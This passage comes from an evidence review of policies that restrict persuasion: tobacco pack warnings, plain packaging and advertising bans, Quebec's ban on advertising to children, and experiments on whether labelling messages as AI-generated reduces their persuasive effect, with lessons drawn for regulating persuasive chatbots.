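The most favourable evidence comes from *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions to tackle smoking* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covers 476 studies. A network meta-analysis can compare policies that researchers never tested against each other, because each study had a similar comparison group without the policy. Health warnings ranked first for increasing both intentions to quit and quitting. Their odds ratio for quitting was 1.79, compared with 1.20 for tax rises and 1.08 for anti-smoking campaigns. If 5% of smokers would otherwise have quit, an odds ratio of 1.79 would raise that to about 8.6%.

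The figure of 1.79 is well inside the San Diego trial's confidence interval for quitting, so the two results are compatible even though they seem to conflict. It is less clear how far to trust the ranking. The pooled estimate for warnings and quitting came from only six studies, compared with 18 for taxes and 20 for campaigns. Akter and colleagues classified 352 of the 476 studies as observational and the rest as quasi-experimental, so none randomly assigned who got the policy. Smokers who are already thinking about quitting may pay more attention to warnings, and in a study that surveys people only once, this can look like an effect of the warnings. The review also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results are more likely to be published, and it combined text warnings with picture warnings.

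The ranking also measures quitting, not how many people smoke. In the network analysis, smoking bans, campaigns and tax rises all reduced the share of people who smoke. That part of the analysis left out warnings on their own because only one study supplied a suitable figure. An earlier review, *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* (2012), found only four studies of warnings that measured either quitting or smoking rates, and did not estimate an effect. By 2024 there was much more evidence on quitting, but hardly any more that isolated the effect of warnings on smoking rates.

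The randomised trials are therefore a better guide to the size of the effect, which appears to be real but smaller than 1.79. Outside a trial, a warning may also work together with a higher price or a television campaign, and the smoker's friends see it on their own packs too. Observational studies can capture these combined effects but can't separate out the warning's share.

### What most disclosures lack

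Graphic warnings had modest effects even though they are an unusually forceful form of disclosure. Both trials tested whether pictures worked better than a text warning on the side of the pack. A line of text at the top of a chat is more like that side warning than the picture on the front, so the success of graphic warnings is poor evidence that such a line would work.

The pictures are also large and unpleasant. Brewer and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these two features, because only their picture labels covered the top half of the pack on both sides. Smokers' knowledge of the risks seems to have mattered less than how the pictures made them feel. Irvine and Nguyen describe such a warning as a counter-cue that interrupts the temptation to smoke as it arises. On this account, the graphic warnings that cigarette companies pay to print are themselves partly persuasion.

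Someone who smokes a pack a day may see the warning on the pack 7,300 times a year, usually just before taking out a cigarette. Few other disclosures reach people so often at the moment of choice, though the repetition presumably makes the warning lose its effect sooner.

Governments therefore have to keep changing the pictures, and the companies that print them have reasons to make them weaker. In 2008 New Zealand introduced seven rotating pictures and required companies to print all of them equally often. Winnall and colleagues report that on discarded packs collected afterward, the less disturbing pictures appeared more often than the most disturbing ones.

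Some warnings also tell smokers how to get help with quitting. Calls to telephone services for quitters rose in the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand after packs carried the number. Brewer and colleagues left the number off their labels and think the effect might have been larger with it. *Self-reported attention and responses to cigarette package labels* reports a two-week trial with 356 smokers. Leaflets with quitting advice inside the pack and large pictures on the outside each increased how often smokers noticed and read the information.

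Finally, a large warning takes space away from the brand. That may help, but the results for blank packs in San Diego suggest that losing brand space wasn't what affected smokers there. Smokers whose packs had neither a logo nor a picture enjoyed their cigarettes as much as before and smoked about as many as those with ordinary packs. However, they were adults who already smoked every day, and the case for plain packaging depends at least as much on people who haven't started.

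## Did plain packaging reduce smoking?

Plain packaging laws remove design features that help sell cigarettes by requiring one drab colour, one pack shape and one typeface for the brand name, and by banning logos and other decoration. They restrict design without giving smokers new information or banning the sale of cigarettes. The best estimates suggest that plain packs, together with larger warnings, cut Australia's smoking rate by about half a percentage point in under three years. There is no convincing evidence from any country of how much plain packs achieve alone.

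Lawmakers turned to the pack after they had banned most other tobacco advertising. According to the Australian Department of Health's *Post-Implementation Review Tobacco Plain Packaging* (2016), Australia's plain packaging law aimed to make tobacco less appealing, make health warnings more effective, and stop packs from misleading people about the harm of tobacco.

The evidence is clearest on appeal. *Tobacco packaging design for reducing tobacco use* (McNeill, Gravely and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of 51 studies, found that people consistently rated plain packs as less appealing than branded ones and generally thought the tobacco in them tasted worse. In one American experiment, young women picked branded packs designed for women 2.7 times as often as plain packs with the same brand names. A similar British experiment found a much smaller gap, with 52% accepting a branded pack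 and 45% a plain one. These experiments measured pack choice, and none of the 51 studies measured how many people started smoking.

### Australia

Australian shops have had to sell all tobacco in plain packs since 1 December 2012. The prime minister had announced the policy in April 2010, before officials finished the impact assessment that government rules required. The health department therefore had to review the policy after it took effect, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Post–implementation Review*.

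The department hired the economist Tasneem Chipty, who had also testified for Australia in trade disputes over the law. Chipty's (2016) *Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure* used survey data on whether people smoked, collected from about 4,500 people a month between January 2001 and September 2015. The statistical model allowed for tax rises, the 2006 picture warnings, people's age, income and education, and a steady long-term trend. Chipty attributed any further drop after December 2012 to the packaging changes.

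On average, 19.4% of people smoked in the 34 months before the packaging changes and 17.2% in the 34 months after, a fall of 2.2 percentage points. The model predicted that 17.77% would have smoked without the changes, about 0.55 points more than actually did. The claim that packaging caused a quarter of the fall comes from dividing 0.55 by 2.2. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.55-point estimate ran from 0.095 to 1.01 points, so the share could be anything from 4% to 46%.

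Chipty also could not separate the effect of plain packs from that of the larger picture warnings Australia introduced at the same time. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's 2025 *Do pictorial health warnings and plain packaging work?* omits this and credits plain packaging with the full quarter of the decline in smoking prevalence.

McNeill and colleagues found only one study that measured the smoking rate. It covered about 700,000 Australians up to a year after the change and found that the odds of smoking fell by 3.7%, which would lower a smoking rate of 18% to about 17.5%. The reviewers rated their certainty in this result as low, which on their scale means that the true effect "may be substantially different". The figure is very close to Chipty's, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates come from the same data, as Halkjelsvik, Gasparrini and Vedøy (2021) point out in *The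 Short-term Impact of Standardised Packaging on Smoking and Snus Use*.

Other Australian results are mixed. The share of smokers who had tried to quit in the past month rose from 20.2% to 26.6% a year after the change, and calls to a quitting helpline rose by 78%. People who kept smoking daily still smoked about 15 cigarettes a day. At outdoor cafés, the share of packs that smokers covered with a phone or wallet rose from 4.0% to 8.9%, but fell back to 4.4% a year later.

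Chipty expected the effect to grow over time as fewer young people started smoking. The official figures quoted in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Post implementation evidence from Australia* provide little evidence of this. Daily smoking among adults fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2010 and 2013, 0.5 between 2013 and 2016, and 1.2 between 2016 and 2019. The slowest fall was between 2013 and 2016, the first of these periods with plain packs in shops throughout, even though Australia raised tobacco tax several times in those years. Smoking might still have fallen less, or risen, without plain packs.

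### Countries that followed

By December 2023, 25 countries had adopted plain packaging. England's evidence is the most detailed. *Impact of Standardised Packaging of Tobacco Products Regulations on cigarette consumption* (Buss, Kock et al., 2024) analysed monthly surveys of 257,929 people from November 2007 to January 2020. After allowing for tax rises, anti-smoking campaigns, other tobacco laws, e-cigarettes and quitting aids, it found no fall in smoking among 16–24-year-olds that could be distinguished from zero when the law took effect. The data suggested a fall before these adjustments, which reduced the estimate by two-thirds.

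The adjusted estimate was a fall of 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.9 to a rise of 1.9. These figures look like percentage points, which would fit a survey that reached only about 250 young people a month. However, Buss and colleagues describe their unadjusted figure of 3.1 as a relative fall of 3%, or about 0.8 percentage points. On either reading, the interval includes both no effect and an effect as large as Australia's.

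The adjustment may also have hidden part of a real effect. If plain packs pushed young smokers towards quitting aids or e-cigarettes, a model that holds the use of those products constant will not count quitting that way as an effect of the packs. Buss and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to know whether fewer young people had started smoking.

They also discuss an earlier English study by Opazo Breton and colleagues, which found a sudden fall in the odds of smoking when the law took effect in May 2016. Companies had a year to switch, and most plain packs reached shops between January and April 2017. Opazo Breton and colleagues suggest that smokers reacted to the announcement. That is possible, but a fall that came before most smokers had plain packs is weak evidence that the packs themselves reduced smoking. For 18–25-year-olds, the study reported an odds ratio of 1.29 after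 May 2017. That means higher odds of smoking, although Buss and colleagues discuss it as a reduction.

Norway provides the cleanest test because it kept its old warnings when it introduced plain packs in July 2018. Halkjelsvik and colleagues published their method before the law took effect, so they couldn't choose one to fit the results. They estimated that daily smoking was 0.47 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, with an interval from 1.12 points lower to 0.18 points higher. Their more reliable sample, drawn at random from the population, showed a fall of only 0.10 points. They concluded that they could neither confirm nor rule out an effect on smoking. Plain packs did not reduce men's use of snus, a tobacco placed under the lip. Snus tins carry only a mild text warning, and the researchers suggest that plain packs may work better when the warning is strong.

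Studies from France and Singapore say less about smoking rates:

- In France, 5.9% of smokers in 2016 said they were often or always embarrassed to take out their pack because of how it looked. By 2018, a year after plain packs and larger warnings arrived, 15.5% did, as Pasquereau, Guignard and colleagues (2022), in *Plain packaging on tobacco products in France*, report.
- In Singapore, Ng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of standardized tobacco packaging on smoking-related behaviors and perceptions in Singapore*, followed 1,873 smokers and found that 11.7% had quit about a year after the law. Some smokers quit every year, though, and the study had no comparison group. The share who had tried to quit in the past year fell from 52.9% to 45.6%.

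*Plain Packaging*, a July 2026 review that argues for the policy in the Middle East, expresses more confidence that plain packs reduce smoking than the national estimates justify.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Almost every country that introduced plain packs changed something else at about the same time.

| Country | Plain packs in all shops | What else changed around then |
|---|---|---|
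| Australia | December 2012 | Larger picture warnings; tobacco tax up 25% in April 2010 and 12.5% in both December 2013 and September 2014 |
| France | January 2017 | Larger picture warnings |
| England | May 2017 | Larger picture warnings; minimum pack of 20 cigarettes or 30 g of loose tobacco; tax rises |
| Norway | July 2018 | Nothing else on the pack |
| Singapore | July 2020 | The Covid-19 pandemic |

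England's pack-size rule could easily have affected young people by itself. Before the change, about 13% of the cigarette packs people bought held ten cigarettes, and 68% held between 11 and 19. A teenager who used to buy ten now had to pay for twenty. If youth smoking fell, the higher cost of a pack might explain the drop just as well as plain packaging does.

The expected effect is also too small to detect quickly. Chipty gives an example in which a law immediately cuts the number of young people who start smoking by 20% and raises the number who quit by 20%. The national smoking rate would be only 0.07 points lower after one year and 0.18 points lower after three. Chipty's estimate, from almost 800,000 interviews, had a margin of error of about 0.46 points, so it would probably have missed the effect of a law that worked only on young people, who matter most to the case for plain packs.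 The estimated fall of 0.55 points is three times the three-year fall in the example, so if it is right, many adults must have quit too, or something other than the packaging contributed.

### The industry's objections

Tobacco companies argued that plain packaging had no effect on smoking. Japan Tobacco International's *Australian Government Report Jumps to Conclusions to Mask Failure of 'Plain' Packaging* (2016) points out that smoking in Australia had been falling for years before the law. Chipty's model allowed for a steady decline, but it can't rule out that something other than packaging sped up the decline.

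Philip Morris International funded two papers by the economists Kaul and Wolf, who used part of the same Australian survey. They found no effect on 14–17-year-olds and no lasting effect on the population as a whole. Diethelm and Farley's reanalysis of the data found a clear fall, but Halkjelsvik and colleagues describe it as the work of an anti-tobacco organisation. Halkjelsvik and colleagues also cite a reanalysis commissioned by Kaul and Wolf's university. It found signs of a fall of about 0.5 points among minors, which was not statistically significant, and described the results for adults as "considerably less convincing". A study comparing Australia with New Zealand, which did not have plain packs at the time, also found no significant effect. The companies can fairly say that the effect is uncertain, but this evidence doesn't show that it is zero.

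Japan Tobacco International also said that smokers "just switched to cheaper cigarettes", as quoted in Tobacco Reporter's *Plain pack review on shaky ground* (2016). This is plausible because price matters more when packs look alike. In the year before English shops had to sell only plain packs, tobacco companies concentrated on their low-price products. The comparison with New Zealand also found weak signs that Australians smoked more cigarettes per week after the change, as they might if they were buying cheaper ones.

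The prediction that plain packs would boost illegal sales has much less support. Companies argued that plain packs would be easier to fake and that illegal branded packs would look more attractive. Jones, Best and Moodie surveyed the same panel of British smokers repeatedly for *No Change in Illicit Tobacco Use Following the Introduction of Standardised Packaging?* (2025). In 2016, 13.2% had recently bought tobacco that they thought was smuggled or fake, or that lacked the proper warnings. The figure was 11.4% in 2019 and 11.2% in 2022. Buyers mostly wanted a low price and rarely mentioned attractive packs. Smokers may not admit to illegal purchases, and about half the panel had dropped out by 2022, but the result was similar among people who answered every survey.

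Laverty, Millett and colleagues (2020), in *Introduction of standardised packaging and availability of illicit cigarettes*, compared Britain, Ireland and France with other EU countries. The share of people who had ever been offered illegal cigarettes fell from 19.8% to 18.1% in the three countries with plain packs, and from 19.6% to 17.0% elsewhere. The difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

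### What a small effect is worth

Plain packaging needed only a small effect to be worthwhile. The Australian Department of Health put the industry's cost of complying at A$73.87 million, all of it for the changeover. It valued a fall of 0.07 percentage points in the smoking rate, or 15,057 fewer smokers over ten years, at A$273 million. On those figures, the benefit covers the cost if the law leads to about 4,000 fewer smokers, a fall of roughly 0.02 points, which is far too small for any survey to detect. The calculation leaves out any loss in brand value, but the estimated benefit is more than three times the compliance cost.

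That argument depends on how deadly smoking is. Nobody can yet put a similar value on making a chatbot slightly less persuasive, so a government would need better evidence that removing a persuasive feature works. That evidence would also be easier to get, because a software company can give a random half of its users a restricted chatbot and compare the two groups within weeks, whereas Australia could not have given plain packs to a random half of its smokers for three years.

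Restricting chatbot design might have a much larger effect than plain packaging. Most smokers are addicted to nicotine, and plain packaging does nothing about the addiction, which fits the San Diego results for blank packs. Limiting the speed and length of an AI's responses, which eliminated its advantage over coached debaters, acts directly on how it persuades.

Tobacco companies in countries with plain packs introduced new flavours, filters and pack sizes, and gave their products more evocative names, according to the WHO Regional Office for Europe. Singapore's law standardised cigarette size and filter colour as well as the pack. The share of smokers in the Singapore study who used flavoured cigarettes still rose from 42% to 60%, although part of the rise may reflect a change in the survey question. A chatbot has far more features than a cigarette pack, so a rule that lists forbidden features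 would probably need frequent updating.

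## What happened when advertising to young people was banned?

Advertising bans go further than plain packaging because they remove the message from television, magazines, billboards and other media. Most tobacco bans cover every audience, although their supporters mainly hope to stop teenagers from starting to smoke. Quebec bans advertising of any product to children under thirteen. Both kinds of ban seem to have reduced what people bought or smoked, but the tobacco evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures, and the effects depended heavily on where advertisers could still reach people.

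### Did fewer teenagers start smoking?

*Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies published up to April 2024, with about half a million participants. Bans were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking (95% confidence interval 5% to 32%) and a 37% lower risk of starting to smoke (18% to 52%). The review found no clear evidence that bans help smokers quit (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.86 to 1.40).

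A Griffith University press release, carried in Scimex's *Tobacco advertising and sponsorship bans linked to 20% lower odds of smoking*, described a 20% drop in smoking, but 20% lower odds means a smaller drop in the share of people who smoke. If 20% of people smoke, cutting the odds by 20% lowers that share to 16.7%, or by 3.3 percentage points. That is still six times Chipty's estimate for Australia's plain packs and larger warnings. Either advertising bans reduce smoking much more than packaging laws do, or the pooled figure includes the effects of other changes.

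The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of it. According to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group. If smoking was already falling because of taxes or changing attitudes, the whole fall would look like an effect of the ban. The reduction was larger in studies that ran for five to ten years than in shorter ones. Bans may work slowly, as children grow up without seeing cigarette advertisements, but a long-running decline unrelated to advertising would produce the same pattern.

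The studies' results also differed. I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, was 98.7% for smoking, 95% for starting and 58.5% for quitting. The pooled 20% is an average over places where bans seem to have had very different effects, so a government can't expect the same result from its own ban. The result for starting, which matters most here, comes from four studies, and the one for quitting comes from three, all of which lost many participants.

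Bans could plausibly affect starting more than quitting, though, because nicotine keeps daily smokers buying cigarettes. Nelson (2003), in *Youth Smoking Prevalence in Developed and Developing Countries*, describes one way advertising could encourage young people to start. They tend to overestimate how many others smoke, and advertising may reinforce that impression, which makes smoking look normal and addiction look less likely. In one experiment Nelson cites, non-smoking 12- and 13-year-olds who saw cigarette advertisements thought more favourably of classmates who smoked. According to *Tobacco in Australia*, researchers who studied Britain's ban, which took effect in stages between 2003 and 2005, concluded that it could lower teenagers' intention to smoke by making smoking seem less normal.

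Nelson tested whether advertising bans affected actual smoking among young people, using two international school surveys from 1997 to 2001. One covered 24 developed countries and the other 42 developing ones. Neither partial nor complete bans had a noticeable effect on how many young people smoked. Nelson discloses that he had been a consultant to a law firm representing the tobacco industry, but the bigger problem is the study's design, which compares countries at a single moment. If a country banned advertising because many of its teenagers smoked, the ban would look like a failure even if smoking fell afterwards.

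Palali and van Ours (2019), in *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation*, did better on this point. They matched survey answers from eleven European countries about the age at which people had started smoking to the policies in force at the time. The countries had acted in different years, so the study could compare teenagers who grew up under different rules. Higher prices made young men less likely to start, but not young women. Advertising bans, health warnings and smoke-free laws had no detectable effect on either. People may misremember when they started, which would make any effect harder to detect, but the result is still serious evidence against the 37% figure. Bans probably do stop some teenagers from starting, but the true figure for a typical ban is more likely below 37% than above it.

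### Partial and comprehensive bans

Economists have mostly studied whether bans reduce total tobacco consumption, rather than the effect of banning advertising to young people. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, used data from 22 rich countries and counted how many of seven advertising channels each country had closed in each year: television, radio, print, outdoor, cinema, shop displays and sponsorship. They classed three or four closed channels as a limited ban and five or more as a comprehensive one. After controlling for price, income, unemployment, lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year, they found that comprehensive bans cut consumption by 6.3% and limited bans had little or no effect.

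The result is more fragile than its many citations suggest. Blecher (2008), in *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries*, explains that Saffer and Chaloupka first analysed 1970 to 1992, using four sets of consumption data. Comprehensive bans were associated with slightly higher consumption in all four, though mostly the difference was not statistically significant. When they restricted the analysis to 1984 onwards, comprehensive bans were associated with significantly lower consumption in all four. They reasoned that too few countries had changed their laws before 1983 for the data to show much. That is fair, but choosing the period after seeing the first results makes a chance finding more likely.

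Blecher extended the analysis to 51 countries, 30 of them developing, for the years 1990 to 2003. Across all the countries, comprehensive bans again cut consumption, by 6.7%, and limited bans again had no clear effect. In the developing countries alone, limited bans cut consumption by 13.6% and comprehensive bans by 23.5%. Blecher suggests that advertising has more influence there because people know less about the harm of smoking.

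The 13.6% estimate needs caution because it depends on a handful of countries. Hardly any developing countries had limited bans: one of the 30 did in 1990 and none did by 2005, since countries tended to move quickly from a limited ban to a comprehensive one. When Blecher added the previous year's consumption to the model to allow for addiction, the effect of bans disappeared across the whole sample and remained only weakly for comprehensive bans in developing countries. But the effect of price also disappeared in that model. The evidence that price affects smoking is about as strong as any in this field, so the model may have been too weak to detect much.

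Nelson had also published a study of adults in 20 rich countries, which found no effect from bans of any strength. He argued that declines in smoking lead to tobacco advertising bans, rather than the reverse, because smokers no longer have the votes to prevent them. This is a good objection to studies that only compare countries with and without bans. But according to Blecher, Nelson's own test failed to show that falling consumption had led to the bans.

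| Study | Countries | Partial ban | Comprehensive ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffer and Chaloupka | 22 rich | Little or no effect | Consumption down 6.3% |
| Blecher, all countries | 51 | No clear effect | Consumption down 6.7% |
| Blecher, developing countries | 29 | Consumption down 13.6% | Consumption down 23.5% |
| Nelson, adults | 20 rich | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Nelson, school pupils | 24 developed, 42 developing | No clear effect on smoking | No clear effect on smoking |

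Reviews written before Saad's were cautious. Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues (2007), in *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy*, found 24 studies that tracked consumption over time. In 18 of them consumption was lower with a ban, but only ten of those results were statistically significant. If bans had no effect, 18 or more of 24 independent studies would show lower consumption only about once in 90 tries. But these studies were far from independent, because 15 of them analysed the same event, the 1971 American ban on television and radio advertising.

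*Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* (2012) rated the evidence on advertising bans "insufficient". It found five studies of how bans affected smoking rates, and none of how they affected starting or quitting. Three of the five covered young people. Two of these showed a decline in smoking but had no control group, and the third, from Australia, found slightly higher odds of smoking where shop and outdoor advertising laws were stricter. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control policies* (Hoffman and Tan, 2015) covered four reviews of advertising bans, none of which found clear reductions in smoking. Evidence for taxes and smoke-free laws was much stronger.

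Saad's review is newer and includes studies of whether people start smoking, which the 2012 review looked for and did not find. But most of its studies examined partial bans, which the consumption studies found had almost no effect in rich countries. The two sets of results are consistent only if partial bans affect teenagers without much affecting total sales, or if Saad's figures include the effects of other causes. Both explanations could be true. Teenagers who have just started smoking buy few cigarettes, so a fall in their number would barely change national sales for years.

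### Where the advertising goes

The usual explanation for the weakness of partial bans is substitution, in which companies move their advertising from a closed channel to an open one. *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (Saffer, 2003) starts from diminishing returns. The first advertisements in a channel sell more than later ones, until extra spending achieves nothing. A company that loses one channel moves its money to the others, where each pound or dollar is somewhat less effective. Its total spending may not fall, and could even rise if it tries to make up the lost sales.

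Suppose, with invented numbers, that sales from each channel grow with the square root of the money spent on it, and that a company divides a budget of 100 equally among seven channels. If a ban closes three channels and the company moves their money to the other four, its advertising loses 24% of its effect. If the ban then closes three more and all the money goes to the last channel, the advertising loses another 38% of the original effect. The first closures reduce the effect less because the company can still spread its money over several channels. The company could also offset the first three closures by raising its budget to 175.

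Tobacco companies have tended to respond to advertising restrictions by moving their spending elsewhere. After the American broadcast ban, according to one study in Quentin's review, total advertising spending fell at first but spending on print rose strongly. Another study found that advertising spending rose 200% between 1970 and 1980, though inflation was high in those years. When tobacco companies gave up billboards under their 1998 settlement with American states, they moved money into shops, according to the Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health. Evidence from Massachusetts showed that cigarette advertising in magazines also increased after the settlement, particularly in magazines with many young readers, so a rule meant to protect teenagers may have led companies to advertise to them somewhere else. In Australia, companies moved resources into shops and other outlets after two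 more states banned tobacco sponsorship.

The American broadcast ban also had the unintended effect of ending broadcasters' obligation to air anti-smoking messages. Until 1971, a rule called the Fairness Doctrine had required one for every five cigarette advertisements. One of the studies in Quentin's review estimated that consumption was 4.9% higher after the ban, though the figure was not statistically significant. A study of 12- to 17-year-olds between 1966 and 1970, which Nelson summarises, found that the anti-smoking messages had reduced the share of teenagers who smoked, especially in the messages' first year. They had offset nearly all of the small increase in smoking associated with watching more television. American teenagers may therefore have been better protected in 1970, when they heard both kinds of message, than a year later, when they heard neither, though this rests on a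 rough measure of what each teenager had seen.

### Quebec's children

Most tobacco studies can't separate the effect of an advertising ban from other changes in the country at the time. Dhar and Baylis (2011) used a better comparison in *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children*. They used household spending surveys from 1984 to 1992 to test whether Quebec's 1980 ban on advertising to children, which the courts upheld, had reduced what families spent on fast food.

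Comparing Quebec with Ontario, the neighbouring province without a ban, would not have been enough, because people in Quebec may simply like different food. So the researchers used a triple difference, which makes three comparisons at once:

1. Households with children against households without them, because the ban concerns advertising aimed at children.
2. French-speaking households against English-speaking ones, because the ban should mainly have affected children who watched French-language television.
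3. Quebec against Ontario, because only Quebec had the ban.

Suppose, using invented figures, that French-speaking families with children in Quebec spend $2 a week more on fast food than French-speaking households without children, while the gap for English-speaking households is $5. The French-speaking gap is $3 smaller, but part of that difference may reflect French-speaking family life and not the ban. Ontario, where Quebec's law doesn't apply, serves as a check. If the gaps there are $4.50 for French speakers and $5 for English speakers, then $0.50 of the difference in Quebec is unrelated to the law, and the estimated effect of the ban is a reduction of $2.50 a week.

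Researchers estimated that Quebec's ban cut weekly fast-food spending by 13%. Local prices or taxes can't explain this, since they would affect every household in the province, with or without children. A taste for home cooking among French speakers could explain it only if that taste were limited to Quebec families with children. That is possible, and because the surveys began four years after the ban, the researchers could not check whether the same gap already existed in the 1970s.

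English-speaking families could serve as the comparison group because the ban worked less well for them. Their children watched American channels, which Quebec couldn't regulate, so they still saw hamburger commercials. French-speaking children had no comparable supply of foreign television in their own language. The 13% is therefore the effect on the families the ban reached. It doesn't apply to the whole province, and it applies even less to a country whose children share a language with a larger neighbour.

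The 13% estimate could be too low or too high. English-speaking children presumably watched some Quebec television too, so the ban may have affected them a little, which would make the estimate too low. It would be too high if fast-food companies responded by spending more on the English-language channels that Quebec's children could still see, because part of the gap would then come from increased advertising to English speakers.

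When Singapore restricted tobacco advertising, cigarette companies bought more television time in Malaysia to reach Singaporean viewers. Philip Morris also got round the rules by promoting a wine cooler in Singapore under the same name as the cigarette it was about to launch.

### Newer limits on food advertising

Britain has tried to protect children by restricting advertising in the places where they see it, whatever audience it is aimed at. Since 5 January 2026, companies may not advertise less healthy food and drink on television before 9 p.m. or pay to advertise it online at any hour. They can still use billboards and promote a brand without showing a particular unhealthy product. Going by the tobacco record, they will probably do both. Eleven months is too short to expect a measurable change in children's weight, and the first useful results will be about what families buy.

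In February 2019, London's transport authority stopped carrying advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar on its trains, buses and stations. *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions on the advertisement of high fat, salt, and sugar products across the Transport for London network* (Yau, Berger and colleagues, 2022) used households in the north of England to estimate what Londoners would otherwise have bought. Purchases of these foods were 6.7% lower than expected, a difference of about 1,000 calories per household per week.

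This effect is surprisingly large for a ban that covered one channel in one city, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that partial bans do nothing. Perhaps this channel matters more than most because people see so many advertisements on the way to work. Something else may also have changed in London but not in the north, and comparing the two regions can't rule that out. The study measured food that people took home, so it would have missed any change in what they ate elsewhere.

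### Coverage, leakage and enforcement

A ban's effect seems to depend first on how many channels it covers, because advertisers use whichever ones remain open. Under Saffer and Chaloupka's classification, a ban could count as comprehensive and still leave two of the seven channels open. By BMJ Group's count, only 17 of the 182 parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty had banned every form of advertising, promotion and sponsorship it lists, and 37 had banned none. Evidence on complete bans is thin partly because so few exist.

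A ban on advertising to young people is less effective when they can easily reach media from outside the area it covers. Quebec's ban was helped by the fact that most of its children spoke French, which limited their exposure to advertising from elsewhere. Few governments can count on a similar language barrier, and online services have made it easier to reach an audience from abroad. A rule that stops domestic companies from running persuasive chatbots for teenagers would do little if those teenagers could use a foreign one in their own language.

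Enforcement is the hardest of the three to measure, because most of the studies record what the law forbids and not whether anyone obeys it. A ban that companies ignore is therefore counted as a ban that doesn't work. The best evidence comes from a related policy, laws against selling cigarettes to minors. Hoffman and Tan cite one review that found these laws reduce youth smoking only with strong enforcement, and another that found no reduction in teenage smoking even when most shops complied. Teenagers can get cigarettes from friends, which would weaken a sales ban more than an advertising ban, but friends can also share links to a chatbot.

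## Does labelling a message as AI-generated make it less persuasive?

An AI-content label restricts a persuader much less than an advertising ban does. Labels seem to make little or no difference to how much a written argument changes readers' minds. They work better on fake photographs and videos, because knowing these are AI-generated gives viewers a reason to disbelieve what they see, but the fakes still have some influence.

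### Written arguments

The most direct test comes from Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They had GPT-4o write a message of about 100 words on each of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes, and corrected its factual errors. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each rated their agreement with one policy statement from 0 to 100, read the message supporting it and rated it again. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author.

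The 2025 preprint *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports that agreement rose by an average of 9.74 points after people read a message. The rise was 9.44 points with an AI label, 10.73 with a human label and 9.35 with no label, and these differences were not statistically significant. Readers had noticed the labels, since 92% of those who received one believed it. Older readers were the one exception, as the message moved them about 3 points less when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human expert had. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

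The important comparison for a labelling law is between the AI label and no label, because texts written by people would normally carry no label. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from 1.73 points less persuasion with the label to 1.96 points more. The label could therefore have removed up to about a fifth of the persuasive effect without the study detecting it, but the interval excludes a reduction of half, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when they disclosed a chatbot's intent.

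The label's wording probably helped the AI, because "expert AI model" praises the source as well as disclosing it. A plain "AI-generated" tag might have put readers off more. The researchers also chose obscure, uncontroversial policies because opinions about them are easy to move, and the results reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024.

Some evidence does suggest that labels can reduce persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made messages correcting health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. In that case, the label weakened messages that most people would want to succeed.

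### Credibility is not persuasion

Labels do more to change what people think of the content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments in which 4,976 Americans and Britons judged news headlines, half of them true and half false, with some versions written by ChatGPT and others by people. In the first experiment, an AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label calling the headline false. The AI label lowered ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and it also lowered them for human-written headlines that the researchers wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

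Readers had assumed that AI wrote the whole article. When Altay and Gilardi explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label had no significant effect.

Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease, written by ChatGPT in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four were based on rumours. A red notice labelling the text as AI-generated made the accurate posts less credible, by about 0.2 on a five-point scale, and made the false ones more credible.

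Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim sound more factual. A simpler explanation may be that the notice just made people less sure of their judgement. The researchers had picked accurate posts that test readers believed and false ones that they doubted, so less certainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle. Four false posts are too few to settle the matter, and the headline experiments found no such reversal. Still, the notice didn't help participants tell true posts from false ones.

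These results are consistent with the finding that labels leave persuasion unchanged, because the experiments measured different things. Credibility is whether people think a message is accurate or trustworthy, willingness to share is whether they say they would pass it on, and attitude change is how far it moves their opinion. These measures can differ even for the same headlines. In Altay and Gilardi's unlabelled group, people rated true headlines as much more accurate than false ones but were slightly more willing to share the false ones.

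*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-made images that had circulated on social media. In the first, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on willingness to share the post. Calling the image "manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was made by AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

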